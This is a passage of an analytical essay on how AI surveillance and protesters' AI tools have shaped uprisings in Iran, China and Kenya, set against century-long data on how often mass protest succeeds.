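At 99.99% accuracy, the police have about 110 people to investigate, ten of whom are real threats. Many detectives would find such a list useful. In Iran, which has roughly 90 million people, the same system would flag about 9,000 innocent people. In August 2025, a police spokesman said officers had arrested 21,000 "suspects" since the war with Israel in June. A government that already makes arrests on this scale could probably tolerate the political consequences of 9,000 false alarms, and it might even harass fewer innocent people than before.

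Cheap AI review could have much the same effect without any single system being so accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that having a human check each alert creates a bottleneck. If a check takes half an hour, 10,000 alerts take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one analyst's time, and the whole of Iran would need around 250 analysts for a year. The government could afford that for one scan but not for one every week. An AI reviewer that could read each flagged person's messages and travel records would remove most of this work. If it cleared 99% of the innocent people flagged and made its mistakes independently of the first system, only about 100 false alarms per million people would remain, though slightly more real threats would be missed.

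Independence is hard to achieve, though. If both systems flag people for leaving their phones at home, the second will clear few of those the first wrongly flagged. Even so, the dilemma is weaker than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest. A ruler will always have to choose between two kinds of error, but may not mind much if both become rare.

Their other two reasons hold up better, because they concern whether such accuracy is possible. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. They use coded language, wear masks or meet in person, so a model trained on last month's behaviour is soon out of date. Information also gets distorted before it reaches senior officials. Local officials who fear blame for unrest leave incidents out of reports, others exaggerate threats to look vigilant, and companies that sell surveillance software overstate how well it works.

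Granovetter's model suggests another difficulty in predicting who will protest. Someone who will join only after a thousand others have may stay home on Monday and protest on Friday without any change in their opinions. To predict that, a system would need to know how many other people will turn out, and why. Predicting who might start a protest is probably easier, and catching those people might be enough to prevent some protests.

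Once an uprising is under way, false alarms are no longer the state's main problem. Suppose that 5% of the population is on the streets. A system with only 99% accuracy would be correct for about 84% of the people it flagged, but it would flag 59,000 in every million, or more than five million Iranians. The state would then need enough cells to hold them and enough loyal officers to make the arrests, which is close to the position Iran's government was in on 8 January.

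### China's protests of 2022

China is the main example of what Anastasopoulos and Lian call "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control, provokes a backlash and then abruptly loosens it. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code that determined whether they could travel or enter public places. Some people had to quarantine because of their codes, with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In 2022, local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings.

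In October 2022 someone hung banners attacking China's "dictator" on a bridge in Beijing. The next month, people in several cities protested against lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to ban. On 7 December the government announced the biggest easing of its pandemic rules so far. It also detained or put pressure on some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of the protests.

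This shows that a heavily surveilled population can still protest and get a policy changed. It is weaker evidence about prediction errors, because the Henan scandal was about deliberate abuse, in which officials used the tool to stop the people they meant to stop. The protests were also only one of the pressures on the government, since the lockdowns were damaging the economy and local administrations were struggling to maintain them. The Communist Party remained in power throughout, and protesters still cannot remove it.

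### Evidence that surveillance works

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) offers the best evidence against the idea that AI adds little to a ruler's control. The study combined records of unrest across China with government contracts for facial recognition. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million contracts from 2013 to 2019.

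Beraja and colleagues first found that police agencies bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest. Because police buy the most where they expect trouble, a simple comparison could make it look as though cameras cause protests. To avoid this problem, they used the weather, which police can't control and which affects how likely protests are, since fewer people march in heavy rain. They then tested whether weather that makes protests more likely led to less unrest in areas where the police had already built up more AI.

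It did. The same weather had a smaller effect on unrest where police had accumulated more facial recognition by the previous quarter. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that these areas were not calmer simply because they were richer or more modern. Police agencies that had bought more of the technology also went on to hire fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs, so extra police on the street are an unlikely explanation. (Whether AI could eventually replace most of the police is a larger question.)

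The purchases also helped the sellers. Within two years of a first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software products, including some for commercial customers. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys surveillance tools because it fears protest can therefore help fund tools that other governments later buy.

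The study's record of unrest comes from a database built on news reports, so if better-equipped police were also better at keeping protests out of the news, the technology would look more effective than it was. The data end in 2020, before the blank-paper protests and today's language models. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

The result is compatible with what happened in Iran. Most of the incidents in the data were local, and a camera is a greater risk to someone in a crowd of fifty than to someone in a crowd of half a million. Facial recognition may therefore keep some protests from getting started by raising the thresholds of people who would join early, but do little against a protest that is already enormous. There is no comparable study of Iran, where cameras may have prevented many small protests that nobody heard about.

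Surveillance that prevents small protests could also leave rulers less prepared for a large one. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare such surveillance to a panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know whether the guard is watching. People who believe they might be watched hide their opinions, which keeps them quiet but misleads the government about how angry they are. If they see the system fail, as when women in Tehran walked past the cameras with their hair uncovered, their fear may disappear quickly.

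More recent judgements from China specialists are mixed. The political scientist Molly Roberts told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that AI could let a government depend less on human informants and analysts, who have interests of their own. This would ease one of the problems that Anastasopoulos and Lian consider permanent, but Roberts still expects governments and citizens to keep adapting to each other's tactics. Jennifer Pan, who also studies Chinese censorship, noted that AI generates so much new text that sorting through it may not take any less effort.

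Roberts also described an argument by the political scientist Eddie Yang that censorship can undermine the AI that censors use. When people avoid sensitive subjects, a model has few examples from which to learn what to block. In a crisis people suddenly discuss these subjects, and the model fails just when the government most needs it. This may be one reason a government facing an uprising would cut off the whole network, as Iran's did, instead of relying on filtering.

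## Kenya since 2024: protesters who already used AI tools

In Iran, mainly the government used AI, but in Kenya protesters built their own AI tools in June 2024, during a fight over a tax bill. President William Ruto withdrew the bill but stayed in office. The protesters' chatbots probably helped some people understand the bill, but there is little evidence that they brought many people onto the streets and no good evidence that they changed who holds power.

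### A tax bill and the storming of parliament

Ruto's government published the Finance Bill 2024 on 9 May, hoping to raise about 346 billion shillings (roughly $2.7 billion). According to Chambers' *Finance Bill 2024 withdrawn*, its measures included value added tax (VAT) on bread and new taxes on nappies and sanitary towels. According to Tunoi's *How Gen Z used social media to mobilise, sustain resistance* (2025), the first signs of dissent were short TikTok videos about what the bill would cost people. Hashtags followed, and street protests began on 18 June. The protesters called themselves leaderless, partyless and "tribeless", which was unusual in a country where parties rely heavily on ethnic loyalty.

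On the first day of protest the bill's supporters in parliament dropped the bread tax and several others, but the protesters wanted the whole bill withdrawn. Parliament passed it on 25 June. JURIST's *Gen Z Leads Digital Uprising Against Economic Injustice in Kenya* (2024) reports that protesters then broke into the building and took the mace, the ceremonial staff that represents parliament's authority. Police shot demonstrators, and the government called in the army. The next day Ruto said he would not sign the bill. By early July a state-funded human rights body had counted at least 39 deaths, and Development Diaries' *Livestreams, Memes, and Rights* gives a later toll of at least 65 for the year.

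Like Madagascar's movement, Kenya's began to divide just as it succeeded. JURIST's *Withdrawn Finance Bill 2024 leaves loss, mourning and injustice in its wake* (2024) reports that some activists called off a march on the president's residence planned for 27 June, and that others called them sell-outs. The deputy president blamed the head of intelligence for not telling Ruto how widespread the anger was. This fits Anastasopoulos and Lian's point that bad news fails to reach leaders, though the deputy president also had an interest in blaming someone else.

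In July Ruto dismissed nearly all of his cabinet. He then brought back several of them and gave other posts, including the treasury, to senior figures from the main opposition party, the Orange Democratic Movement. Its leader, Raila Odinga, signed a cooperation agreement with Ruto in March 2025. So none of the president's pillars of support abandoned him, and part of the opposition joined them. The government made concessions and stayed in power, though Kenya's voters could already remove it at the next election.

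### The chatbots

Kelvin Onkundi, a software engineer, announced Finance Bill GPT on 13 June 2024. It was a custom version of ChatGPT, which is made by the American company OpenAI. *This Kenyan-made ChatGPT tool answers your questions about the 2024 Finance Bill* (Musau, 2024) reports that Onkundi had given it the bill and some news articles. The builder of a custom version only writes instructions and supplies documents for the existing model to consult when it answers, so one person could make such a tool quickly and cheaply. Press reports inaccurately called this "training". Users could ask how the bill would affect fuel prices, and the chatbot also gave out lawmakers' phone numbers.

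Others followed Onkundi's example. The table draws mainly on Musau (2024), in *How custom ChatGPT tools became the new face of Kenyan civic education*.

| Chatbot | Builder | What it drew on |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Bill GPT | Kelvin Onkundi | The bill, news articles and later a parliamentary committee's report |
| ICT Authority Bill 2024 GPT | Sospeter Mong'are | A bill on information technology |
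| Kenya Law Guide | Kelvin Onkundi | Parts of the constitution, several laws and bills, and an auditor's report |
| SHIF GPT | Marion Kavengi | The benefits and tariffs of a new public health insurance fund |
| Corrupt Politicians GPT | "BenwithSon", an X user | Whatever it found on the web |

Some of these tools appeared too late to have the effects people now credit them with. Finance Bill GPT appeared three days after the official public comment period on the bill closed on 10 June. Citizen Digital published *Kenyan creates ChatGPT tool that exposes all politicians’ corruption cases* on 29 June, after Ruto had given up the bill, so the corruption chatbot can hardly have helped to defeat it.

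The only available usage figure comes from Nation's *When AI helped Gen Z take down the government*, which reports, without giving a source, that Finance Bill GPT answered over 50,000 questions within weeks. If that is right and each user asked, say, five questions, the tool had about 10,000 users in a country of more than 50 million. By comparison, a single live audio discussion on X drew over 100,000 people, according to Global Voices' *Young Kenyans use technology to mobilize against finance bill amid disinformation surge* (2024).

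Nobody appears to have published a test of the chatbots' accuracy. Citizen Digital's journalists found that Finance Bill GPT also answered questions unrelated to the bill, so users could not assume that an answer came from the bill's text. The corruption chatbot was riskier. Its builder said "I have not grounded it with any information", according to The Kenya Times' *How AI Tool Created by Kenyan Exposes Politicians’ Corruption Cases*. It cited sources and indicated whether a politician had been prosecuted or cleared, so careful users could check its answers. But CTech's *Protests in Kenya* reports that typing in Ruto's name produced a list of nine scandals, and people skimming such a list may not separate allegations from proven cases. Mistakes could have been dangerous, because protesters were also sharing databases of politicians' businesses, and Semafor's *Kenyan protesters are using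 AI in their anti-government fight* (2024) reports that people had boycotted and attacked some of these businesses.

### Abductions, trolls and a slow network

Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* (2025) reports that mobile data speeds in three cities fell by nearly 40% on 25 June 2024, a day after the regulator promised not to restrict access. Safaricom, the largest phone company, blamed faults in undersea cables. Many protesters suspected censorship, and some switched to Zello, an app that turns phones into walkie-talkies and needs little data.

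Then critics began to disappear. *Digital Ruptures* (Mwaura, 2025) cites a count by Kenya's human rights commission of at least 82 forced disappearances, with 29 people still missing. Some of those taken had shared satire. The student Billy Mwangi, for example, had posted an AI-generated image of Ruto. Rights groups suspect that phone companies helped the security services track people, but Safaricom says it hands over customer data only under a court order. The suspicion is plausible but unproven, and someone who posts under their own name can be found without phone records.

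The protests returned in June 2025 after a blogger, Albert Ojwang, died in police custody, and crowds also marched on the anniversary of the storming of parliament. One developer released an online panic button that sent a protester's location to trusted contacts. Amnesty International estimates that, across the two years' protests, excessive force killed at least 128 people, and the authorities made 3,000 arrests and carried out more than 83 enforced disappearances (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amnesty International report alleges that state authorities systematically deployed technology-facilitated violence*).

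The government's side used cheap digital methods too. In Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025), a man said he belonged to a network of about 20 people who each earned roughly $190 to $390 a day promoting pro-government messages on X, such as #RutoMustGoOn when #RutoMustGo was trending. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) also found a suspicious group of accounts boosting such hashtags. According to Radar Africa's *Kenyan authorities paid online trolls to threaten Gen Z protesters*, the interior minister told Amnesty in reply that the government does not sanction harassment or violence against any citizen.

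### The arrest of Rose Njeri

Rose Njeri, a 35-year-old software developer, built a website in May 2025 that let people email objections to that year's finance bill. Someone on social media had asked for such a tool, and Njeri volunteered. The site sent parliament's finance committee a ready-made message, which visitors could edit first. Njeri described a simple form with a template, and nothing in that description involves AI, though reports often list the site among Kenya's AI tools.

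Police held Njeri for nearly four days. Prosecutors said the emails had disrupted the committee's system and charged her under the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act with unauthorised interference with a computer system. In June a magistrate refused to admit the two counts because they did not describe a crime, The Standard reported, and discharged her before trial.

Parliament now offers a more elaborate version of the same service. Its CivicAI site summarises bills, answers questions about them and passes comments to the relevant committee, according to the National Assembly of Kenya. People register with their national ID, which guards against one person commenting many times, a weakness of Nepal's Discord poll. But it also gives the state a record of who objected to what, so after 82 disappearances some Kenyans may reasonably prefer a website like Njeri's.

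Kenya's courts have restrained the government on several other occasions:

- In February 2026 a court acquitted David Mokaya, a student whom prosecutors had charged over an AI-generated picture of Ruto's coffin, according to a report by the Committee to Protect Journalists, CPJ's *Kenya court due to rule on cybercrimes law* (2026).
- In March the Court of Appeal struck down two offences of publishing false information because they could punish honest mistakes, according to Ngugi (2026) in *How Courts Are Narrowing the CMCA’s Reach Against Journalists*.
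- In July the High Court struck down a 2025 amendment that let a government committee order websites blocked without a judge's approval, though it upheld the way parliament had passed the law, according to Gichigi (2026) in *High Court strikes down State website-blocking powers in Cybercrimes Act*.

These rulings matter more for the protesters' safety than any of the chatbots did. But they came too late for people who had already spent nights in a cell, and abductors can act before a court rules.

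### From the streets to the voter roll

Parliament brought back some measures from the defeated 2024 bill in other tax laws that December. But in 2025 the finance committee rejected a plan to give the tax authority unrestricted access to taxpayers' data. The 2026 bill proposed taxing more of the fees charged by payment networks and digital platforms, according to EY's *Kenya proposes Finance Bill, 2026*.

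Many young Kenyans concluded that protest had not changed enough and turned to the election due in August 2027. Ademba Allans, a young photojournalist, started a voter registration campaign in March 2026 under the slogans Niko Kadi and Tuko Kadi ("I have" and "we have" the voter's card). The Nordic Africa Institute's *#TukoKadi from streets to ballot box* (2026) describes how the campaign spread through an Instagram feature that invites people to copy a friend's post. Each person posted a picture of their own entry on the voter register. A comedian proposed a concert with a voter's card as the ticket. The campaign refuses to work with any politician.

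Capital FM's *Making politics ‘fun, trendy, sexy’* (2026), a BBC report, says 2.6 million new voters registered, while The Star's *Manyora* (2026) says about 2.3 million. Either number is roughly ten times Ruto's 2022 winning margin of about 233,000 votes. But the campaign cannot be credited with all of them, because the electoral commission was also running a 30-day drive with a target of 2.5 million, according to Nation's *Gen Z vote listing drive*. New voters may also stay at home or vote for Ruto.

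It is less clear whom they would vote for instead. Morara Kebaso, an activist, started a party called Inject in late 2024, and Citizen Digital's *Gen Z political aspirants inspire excitement* describes other protesters declaring for office. None of them leads the national opposition. In a Politrack poll that Capital FM published at the start of October 2026, Ruto had 45.1%, and the next four candidates, all established politicians, had 43.1% between them. A Kenyan president needs more than half the vote, so these figures would mean a second round, in which the opposition would have to unite behind one person. Bangladesh's students found that a large protest movement helps little at the polls without a strong party. Kenya's protesters could still decide the result as swing voters, but the winner would owe them much less than a president from their own ranks would.

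The internet may not stay on throughout the 2027 elections. *Kenya's 2027 Elections Will Test Its Commitment to Digital and Media Rights* (Kambua, 2026) reports that campaigners have won temporary court orders forbidding the government and phone companies to shut it down, but the final ruling is still to come. Kambua also reports that a state commission on ethnic relations has named the misuse of AI as a threat to a peaceful vote. Nation's *Politicians using AI to woo Gen Z voters* reports that politicians are already using AI to find out how well young people know them.

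### How much was due to AI?

*When AI helped Gen Z take down the government* makes the boldest case for the chatbots. It argues that Finance Bill GPT informed a confused generation, which then forced Ruto to retreat. The title overstates the result, since Ruto's government did not fall. The article also treats Njeri's website as part of the same victory, although she built it a year later. It conflates three effects that need different evidence: understanding the bill, joining the protest and changing who rules.

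The chatbot quite likely helped people understand the bill, which was 132 pages long (Sakwa 2024, *Digital Activism*). A tool that answers a shopkeeper's own question has an obvious advantage over a general summary. But volunteers were also explaining the bill on TikTok in many local languages and in sign language. To measure what AI added, researchers could give some people the chatbot, others the videos and others only the text, and test what each group knew. They would also need to count the chatbot's wrong answers, since a confident mistake about a tax could leave someone worse informed than before.

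Explaining the bill to people did not necessarily bring them to the protests. On the day Finance Bill GPT appeared, Musau noted that polls already showed a large majority of Kenyans opposed the bill, so the protesters had little need of a chatbot to persuade people. In Granovetter's terms, doubt about how many others would come was more likely to have held people back. There is no figure for Kenya's chatbots like the one Clarke and Kocak's survey gave for Facebook in Egypt. Afrobarometer's *Predicting protest participation* uses a survey that finished shortly before the protests, and it warns that these data cannot explain who took part.

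A survey of protesters would help, but people who ask a chatbot about tax law are probably more interested in politics to begin with. To address this, researchers could run an experiment before the next finance bill. They could send a chatbot link to a random half of a large sample, then later ask everyone whether they had protested.

Finance Bill GPT could have had a large indirect effect despite low usage. An analysis of 25 million posts about the protests, cited by Global Voices, found that only 2.8% were original and almost 90% were reposts. If a few of the most popular video makers took their facts from the chatbot, its answers could have reached millions of people who never opened it. Researchers could check this by searching the most widely shared posts for the chatbot's characteristic phrases and mistakes.

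The case that AI affected Ruto's decision is weaker still. Protesters circulated lawmakers' phone numbers, and lawmakers received thousands of messages, so the chatbot that gave out these numbers may have added to the pressure. But parliament passed the bill anyway, and Ruto backed down only after the crowd had stormed the building and police had killed protesters. To credit AI, one would have to show that it made the crowd substantially larger and that Ruto would have signed the bill if the crowd had been smaller. The second point would require testimony or records from the people who advised him that night. Six weeks later, students in Bangladesh drove out a prime minister without AI tools playing any notable role.

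## What the cases share, set against a century of uprisings

Protest brought down six of the eight governments, but only two of those six countries now have a government that won a free election.

| Country | How people organised | What the security forces did | Who ruled a year later | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Facebook page, small activist groups | Army dropped the president and took power | Generals | Restored autocracy |
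| Tunisia, 2011 | Local protests, union branches, social media | Army stayed out of government | Elected coalition | Democracy until 2021, then autocracy |
| Sudan, 2019 | Professional unions, neighbourhood committees | Army arrested the president | Officers and civilians together | Restored autocracy, then civil war |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Student network | Army refused to enforce a curfew | Interim civilian government | Democratic transition |
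| Kenya, 2024 | Hashtags, no leaders | Stayed loyal | Same president | Government survives |
| Nepal, 2025 | Youth groups, Discord server | Army accepted the protesters' candidate | Elected government | New elected government |
| Madagascar, 2025 | Social media page | One unit mutinied and its colonel took power | The colonel | Capture |
| Iran, 2022 and 2026 | No central leadership | Fired on crowds | Same government (after 2022) | Government survives |

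Soldiers largely decided whether each ruler fell. In the six countries where the government collapsed, the army turned on it or declined to fight for it, while in Iran and Kenya the security forces stayed loyal. Soldiers also strongly influenced who took power next. Officers kept power for themselves in Egypt and Madagascar and shared it for a while in Sudan, but in Bangladesh and Nepal they accepted a civilian whom the protesters had named.

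The people who called the first protests did not lead the government a year later in any of the eight countries. Some held cabinet posts in Bangladesh and Nepal, and Sudan's protest coalition shared power until the 2021 coup. Better organisation did not reliably produce a better outcome, since Sudan had the best-organised movement and has suffered the worst result. Tunisia is a different kind of exception, because an elected president ended its democracy and the army only helped.

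The two most encouraging outcomes, in Bangladesh and Nepal, are among the most recent. Their elected governments are less than ten months old, and Tunisia looked at least as healthy at that stage.

### A falling success rate

Researchers who study how often uprisings succeed usually count maximalist campaigns, which are mass campaigns to remove a national government or win independence, not just to win a reform. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) counted 628 of them between 1900 and 2019, of which 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods and 303 involved organised armed resistance. Among those that had ended, 51% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded outright, compared with 26% of violent ones.

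The success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65% in the 1990s. Between 2010 and 2019 it was below 34%, while the rate for armed campaigns was 8%. In the 2025 lecture, Chenoweth said both rates were still declining.

In these figures, a campaign counts as a success if the government falls, or the territory becomes independent, within a year of the campaign's peak. By this definition the Egyptians succeeded in 2011 and so did the Malagasy in 2025. The rates therefore measure how often crowds remove rulers, and the record on who rules afterwards is worse.

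The number of attempts has also grown. At least 96 nonviolent maximalist campaigns began in the 2010s, up from 60 in the previous decade, which was itself a record. If phones let weak movements form that would not have started before, the success rate would fall even if no movement was less effective than it would have been before. This may explain part of the decline, though it is hard to say how much.

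### Why easy assembly may weaken a movement

In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the decline mainly to changes in the movements themselves and gave four explanations, one of which is that they have become smaller. The average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but 1.3% since 2010. In a country of 30 million people, such as Nepal, that is a drop from 810,000 people to 390,000.

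Another explanation is that movements rely too much on marches and too little on general strikes and other refusals to cooperate, which put more pressure on a ruler by disrupting the economy. Movements also tolerate more violence at their edges than they used to. About a third of nonviolent movements had a violent fringe between the 1970s and 2010, and more than half did in the 2010s. Violence gives the government an excuse for a crackdown and makes it harder to present the victims as innocent.

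The remaining explanation is digital organising, which brings out large numbers of people at short notice but makes them easier to monitor and less able to plan, negotiate and build on a victory.

Tufekci makes this argument most fully in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), for which she interviewed protesters at Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013 and analysed a survey of more than a thousand people who had joined the Tahrir Square protests. Before the internet, organisers might spend six months preparing one rally. The work was tedious, but it taught them to make decisions together and to handle disagreements and setbacks. Organisers can now use a hashtag to fill a square without doing this work or learning these skills.

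Tufekci compares the internet to the Sherpas who carry oxygen and fix ropes for inexperienced climbers on Everest. With this help, many people reach the summit who couldn't do it alone. But if a storm comes, these climbers are in serious danger because they never learned the skills they need.

People can therefore infer less about a movement from a big march than they used to. The March on Washington in 1963 followed years of bus boycotts, sit-ins and freedom rides, so politicians had good reason to think that the same people could do other things. A crowd of the same size that gathered through a hashtag may have no next step. Tufekci calls the result a "tactical freeze", in which a movement cannot change its methods, negotiate over its demands or push for specific policies after the first big protest. She does not regard such movements as failures, since their first march may be the start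 of a long process.

Egypt and Madagascar fit this account well. Nepal fits less well, because its protesters used a chat platform to agree on a candidate, and the generals then accepted that candidate. Sudan's committees had much of the capacity that Tufekci describes and still lost.

### What phones do to turnout

Phones can help people protest by telling them how many others dislike the government, or by telling them when, where and how those others plan to protest. Little, in *Communication Technology and Protest*, uses a formal model to show that these two kinds of information have different effects. In the simplest version, a person protests if

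$$\hat{q} \ge \frac{k}{b_0 + b_s}.$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the person's estimate of how unpopular the government is, and $k$ is how much the person loses by protesting differently from everyone else, such as by turning up at the wrong place. The person's existing knowledge of other people's plans has precision $b_0$, and the new technology adds $b_s$. More precise knowledge of those plans makes the right-hand side smaller, so protest becomes more likely. Better information about the government's popularity doesn't reliably make protest more likely, because people may learn that the government has more supporters than they thought.

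This could explain why some of the studies Little reviewed found that better communication or new political information increased opposition to the government, while others found the reverse.

Two later studies come closer to isolating cause and effect by finding non-political reasons why some places got the technology before others. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova studied VK, Russia's largest social network. Its first users were students at its founder's university, and their home towns tended to adopt it early. They found that a 10% increase in a city's share of VK users raised the number of people who protested in late 2011 by 19%. VK also increased support for the government, so it probably increased protest more by helping people organise than by turning them against their rulers.

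Manacorda and Tesei's *Liberation Technology* (2020) examines how mobile phones affected protest in Africa between 1998 and 2012. To separate the effect of phones from other causes, it uses local differences in the frequency of lightning, which damages phone equipment and slows the spread of coverage. It finds that phones increased protest during economic downturns, when people had more to protest about, but not in better times.

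These studies give good evidence that phones and social media can bring more people onto the streets. But they measure turnout, not who ruled afterwards. The Russian protests of 2011 were the largest in years but did not bring down the government.

### How rulers adapted

Digital organising cannot fully explain the falling success rate, because armed rebels are also losing more often. In unpublished work with Sooyeon Kang, described in the 2025 lecture, Chenoweth found that even reform movements, such as wage and environmental campaigns, are now defeated more often. In 2020 Chenoweth accepted that governments might be getting better at anticipating and suppressing protest, but blamed the movements' own weaknesses more. By 2025 Chenoweth gave the role of governments much more weight, and argued that the opponents of mass movements had become better at defeating them in general.

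According to Chenoweth, governments have learned what makes movements succeed and now help one another to counter it:

- **Preventing defection.** Instructors warn police and army recruits that protesters who put flowers in their gun barrels work for foreign enemies. Rulers pay off their inner circle, purge or jail people they suspect of disloyalty, and divide the security forces so that one unit's defection does not spread.
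- **Controlling information.** Governments buy or close news outlets, spread rumours and propaganda, and switch the internet off and on as it suits them.
- **Repressing selectively.** They charge a few activists with terrorism or treason and avoid public massacres, which can turn more people against them.
- **Dividing the opposition.** They infiltrate movements, provoke them into violence and stir up conflict between social groups.

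Chenoweth thinks that governments use AI mainly to control information, single out activists and divide opponents, and less to keep their own soldiers loyal. Avoiding bloodshed seems to be safer for many rulers, but Iran's government used indiscriminate violence in January 2026 and survived.

The political scientist Mark Beissinger says in an interview, RevDem's *Mark R. Beissinger*, that governments have also adapted by trying to keep crowds away from centres of power, where they are most dangerous. (Police tried this in Antananarivo in September 2025, with limited success.) Governments now use more force than before, and some crowds respond by rioting. Parties and civic groups struggle to stop the riots because they have few ties to people who organised online.

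### Thirty unusual years

Most discussion of the decline compares recent protests with those of the 1980s and 1990s, but a longer comparison suggests that those decades were the exception. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) examined the years from 1900 to 2019 and found that mass protest made democratic transitions more likely only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s.

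They counted a transition when a country's score for electoral democracy, which V-Dem's experts rate from 0 to 1, rose above 0.4. A campaign had to involve at least 1,000 people in a year and call explicitly for democracy or for related reforms, such as free elections or limits on the ruler's power. Because elections take time to arrange, each campaign's effect could appear while it was under way or in the following two years. With an effect that varies by year, their model is

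$$\Pr(D_{i,t}=1 \mid D_{i,t-1}=0) = f(\theta_t M_{i,t} + x_{i,t}\beta).$$

The left-hand side is the probability that country $i$, which was not a democracy last year, is one this year. $M$ is 1 during a campaign and the two years after it, and 0 otherwise. The term $x$ covers the country's income, its population and how long it has been an autocracy, and $\beta$ measures how much each matters. The function $f$ turns the total into a probability. The number of interest is $\theta_t$, the effect of protest in year $t$.

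Earlier studies generally assumed that the effect of protest, $\theta$, was the same in every year. Under this assumption, Dahl and colleagues also found a clear positive effect, which is the usual basis for saying that protest promotes democracy. But their model failed a test of stability over time for much of the period after the 1940s, most sharply around 1989. When they let the effect of protest change smoothly from year to year, the model improved by about 17 points on a standard score that rewards a closer fit and penalises complexity. Letting any one of the other terms vary instead improved the score by no more than 5 points.

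The estimated effect is close to zero for most of the twentieth century. It becomes clearly positive in the early 1980s and peaks just before 2000. By about 2014 it is no longer distinguishable from zero. Dahl and colleagues also applied the method to rulers losing office and to coup attempts. The next table roughly summarizes what mass protest made more likely in each period.

| Period | Ruler loses office | Coup attempt | Democratic transition |
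|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 to about 1980 | More likely | More likely | No clear effect |
| Early 1980s to mid-1990s | More likely | More likely | More likely |
| Mid-1990s to about 2010 | More likely | No clear effect | More likely |
| Mid-2010s to 2019 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Before the 1980s, protest often helped remove an autocrat without bringing democracy. More recently, it has not clearly helped even to remove autocrats. Six of the eight governments discussed here fell, so these cases probably make protest look more powerful than it has been on average.

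Campaigns and transitions are both rare, so a few chance events could distort the results. To test this, Dahl and colleagues randomly relabelled some of the successes from the peak years as failures. They had to relabel more than 20 before the peak noticeably flattened. The recent decline is less secure, because it would shrink substantially if about ten of the failed campaigns after 2010 had led to democracy instead. Chance is unlikely to account for that many outcomes, so the decline is probably real. But "no clear effect" does not mean that protest had no effect.

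The data also stop in 2019, before the uprisings in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar. Bangladesh may add a democratic transition to the recent record, but Nepal cannot because it was already a democracy. Tunisia's transition counts as a success in a model of this kind, even though its democracy later ended, because the model covers only moves towards democracy.

### Why protest worked then and not now

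Dahl and colleagues checked whether the usual explanations rose and fell along with the effect of protest, and most of them did not:

- **Size.** Campaigns became smaller on average between the late 1980s and 2010, while protest was at its most effective, and then grew again.
- **Leadership.** The share of campaigns with coordinated leadership fell during the best years and rose after 2010.
- **Repression.** On a scale from 0 to 1, physical repression in autocracies with protest campaigns averaged 0.63 in the 1980s and 0.45 in the 2010s.
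- **Location.** Leaving out any one region of the world made little difference to the overall pattern.
- **Social media.** It might account for the decline after 2011, but not for the weak effect before the 1980s, when it did not exist.

The finding on size seems to contradict Chenoweth, but Chenoweth measured the share of the population taking part, while Dahl and colleagues used a six-step scale based on the number of people. In data that Chenoweth helped to develop, they also found slightly smaller campaigns in recent decades. Their better argument is that campaigns before the 1980s were also large, yet rarely led to democracy.

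The argument about social media is weaker. It shows that social media cannot explain the whole curve, but the rise and the fall may have had different causes. The leadership data are also crude, because they count a campaign as coordinated if identifiable people or organisations play a central role in it, even if those leaders cannot change tactics or make a deal. Tufekci's argument is about those abilities, so these results cast some doubt on it without refuting it.

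Dahl and colleagues think the answer more likely lies with the elites around the ruler and with the international setting. In the 1980s and 1990s, officials who abandoned a dictatorship could hope to do well in the democracy that followed. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, for example, a former communist official, became president of Poland in 1995. As fear of communism faded, the United States had less reason to prop up friendly dictators. American pressure on Ferdinand Marcos to hold an early election helped set off the Philippine uprising of 1986. Foreign lenders also sometimes required African governments to make political reforms.

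Conditions later became less favourable. After the September 2001 attacks, Washington gave higher priority to stable allies against terrorism, and China's rise gave autocrats a source of support that did not depend on holding elections. When Egypt's army overthrew Morsi in 2013, the United States avoided calling it a coup.

Dahl and colleagues call these examples suggestive but have not tested this explanation statistically. Chenoweth was sceptical in 2020, pointing out that the United States had helped install many dictators and that mass participation and defection mattered far more than foreign governments. The two views are partly compatible, because foreign governments can influence whether officers defect. Bangladesh's army risked losing the money and prestige it gained from UN peacekeeping, while Sudan's generals had foreign backers.

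If movements fail mainly because they are poorly organised, better tools for planning and negotiating could help a great deal. The tools would help much less if movements fail mainly because generals and officials no longer expect to gain from democracy. The evidence somewhat favours the second explanation, mainly because well-organised and armed movements have been losing too.

### After the ruler falls

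Removing a ruler leads to democracy only about half the time. *Promoting Peace and Democracy after Nonviolent Action Campaigns* (Pinckney 2022) examines 72 transitions that nonviolent campaigns started between 1945 and 2019. Of these, 37 ended in at least a minimal electoral democracy, five in a closed autocracy, and the other 30 somewhere in between.

If a third of campaigns remove the government, as in recent years, and half of those removals lead to democracy, then about one campaign in six does both. This estimate is crude because the two datasets use different definitions. It may also be too optimistic, since Pinckney's cases include the unusually good years of the 1980s and 1990s.

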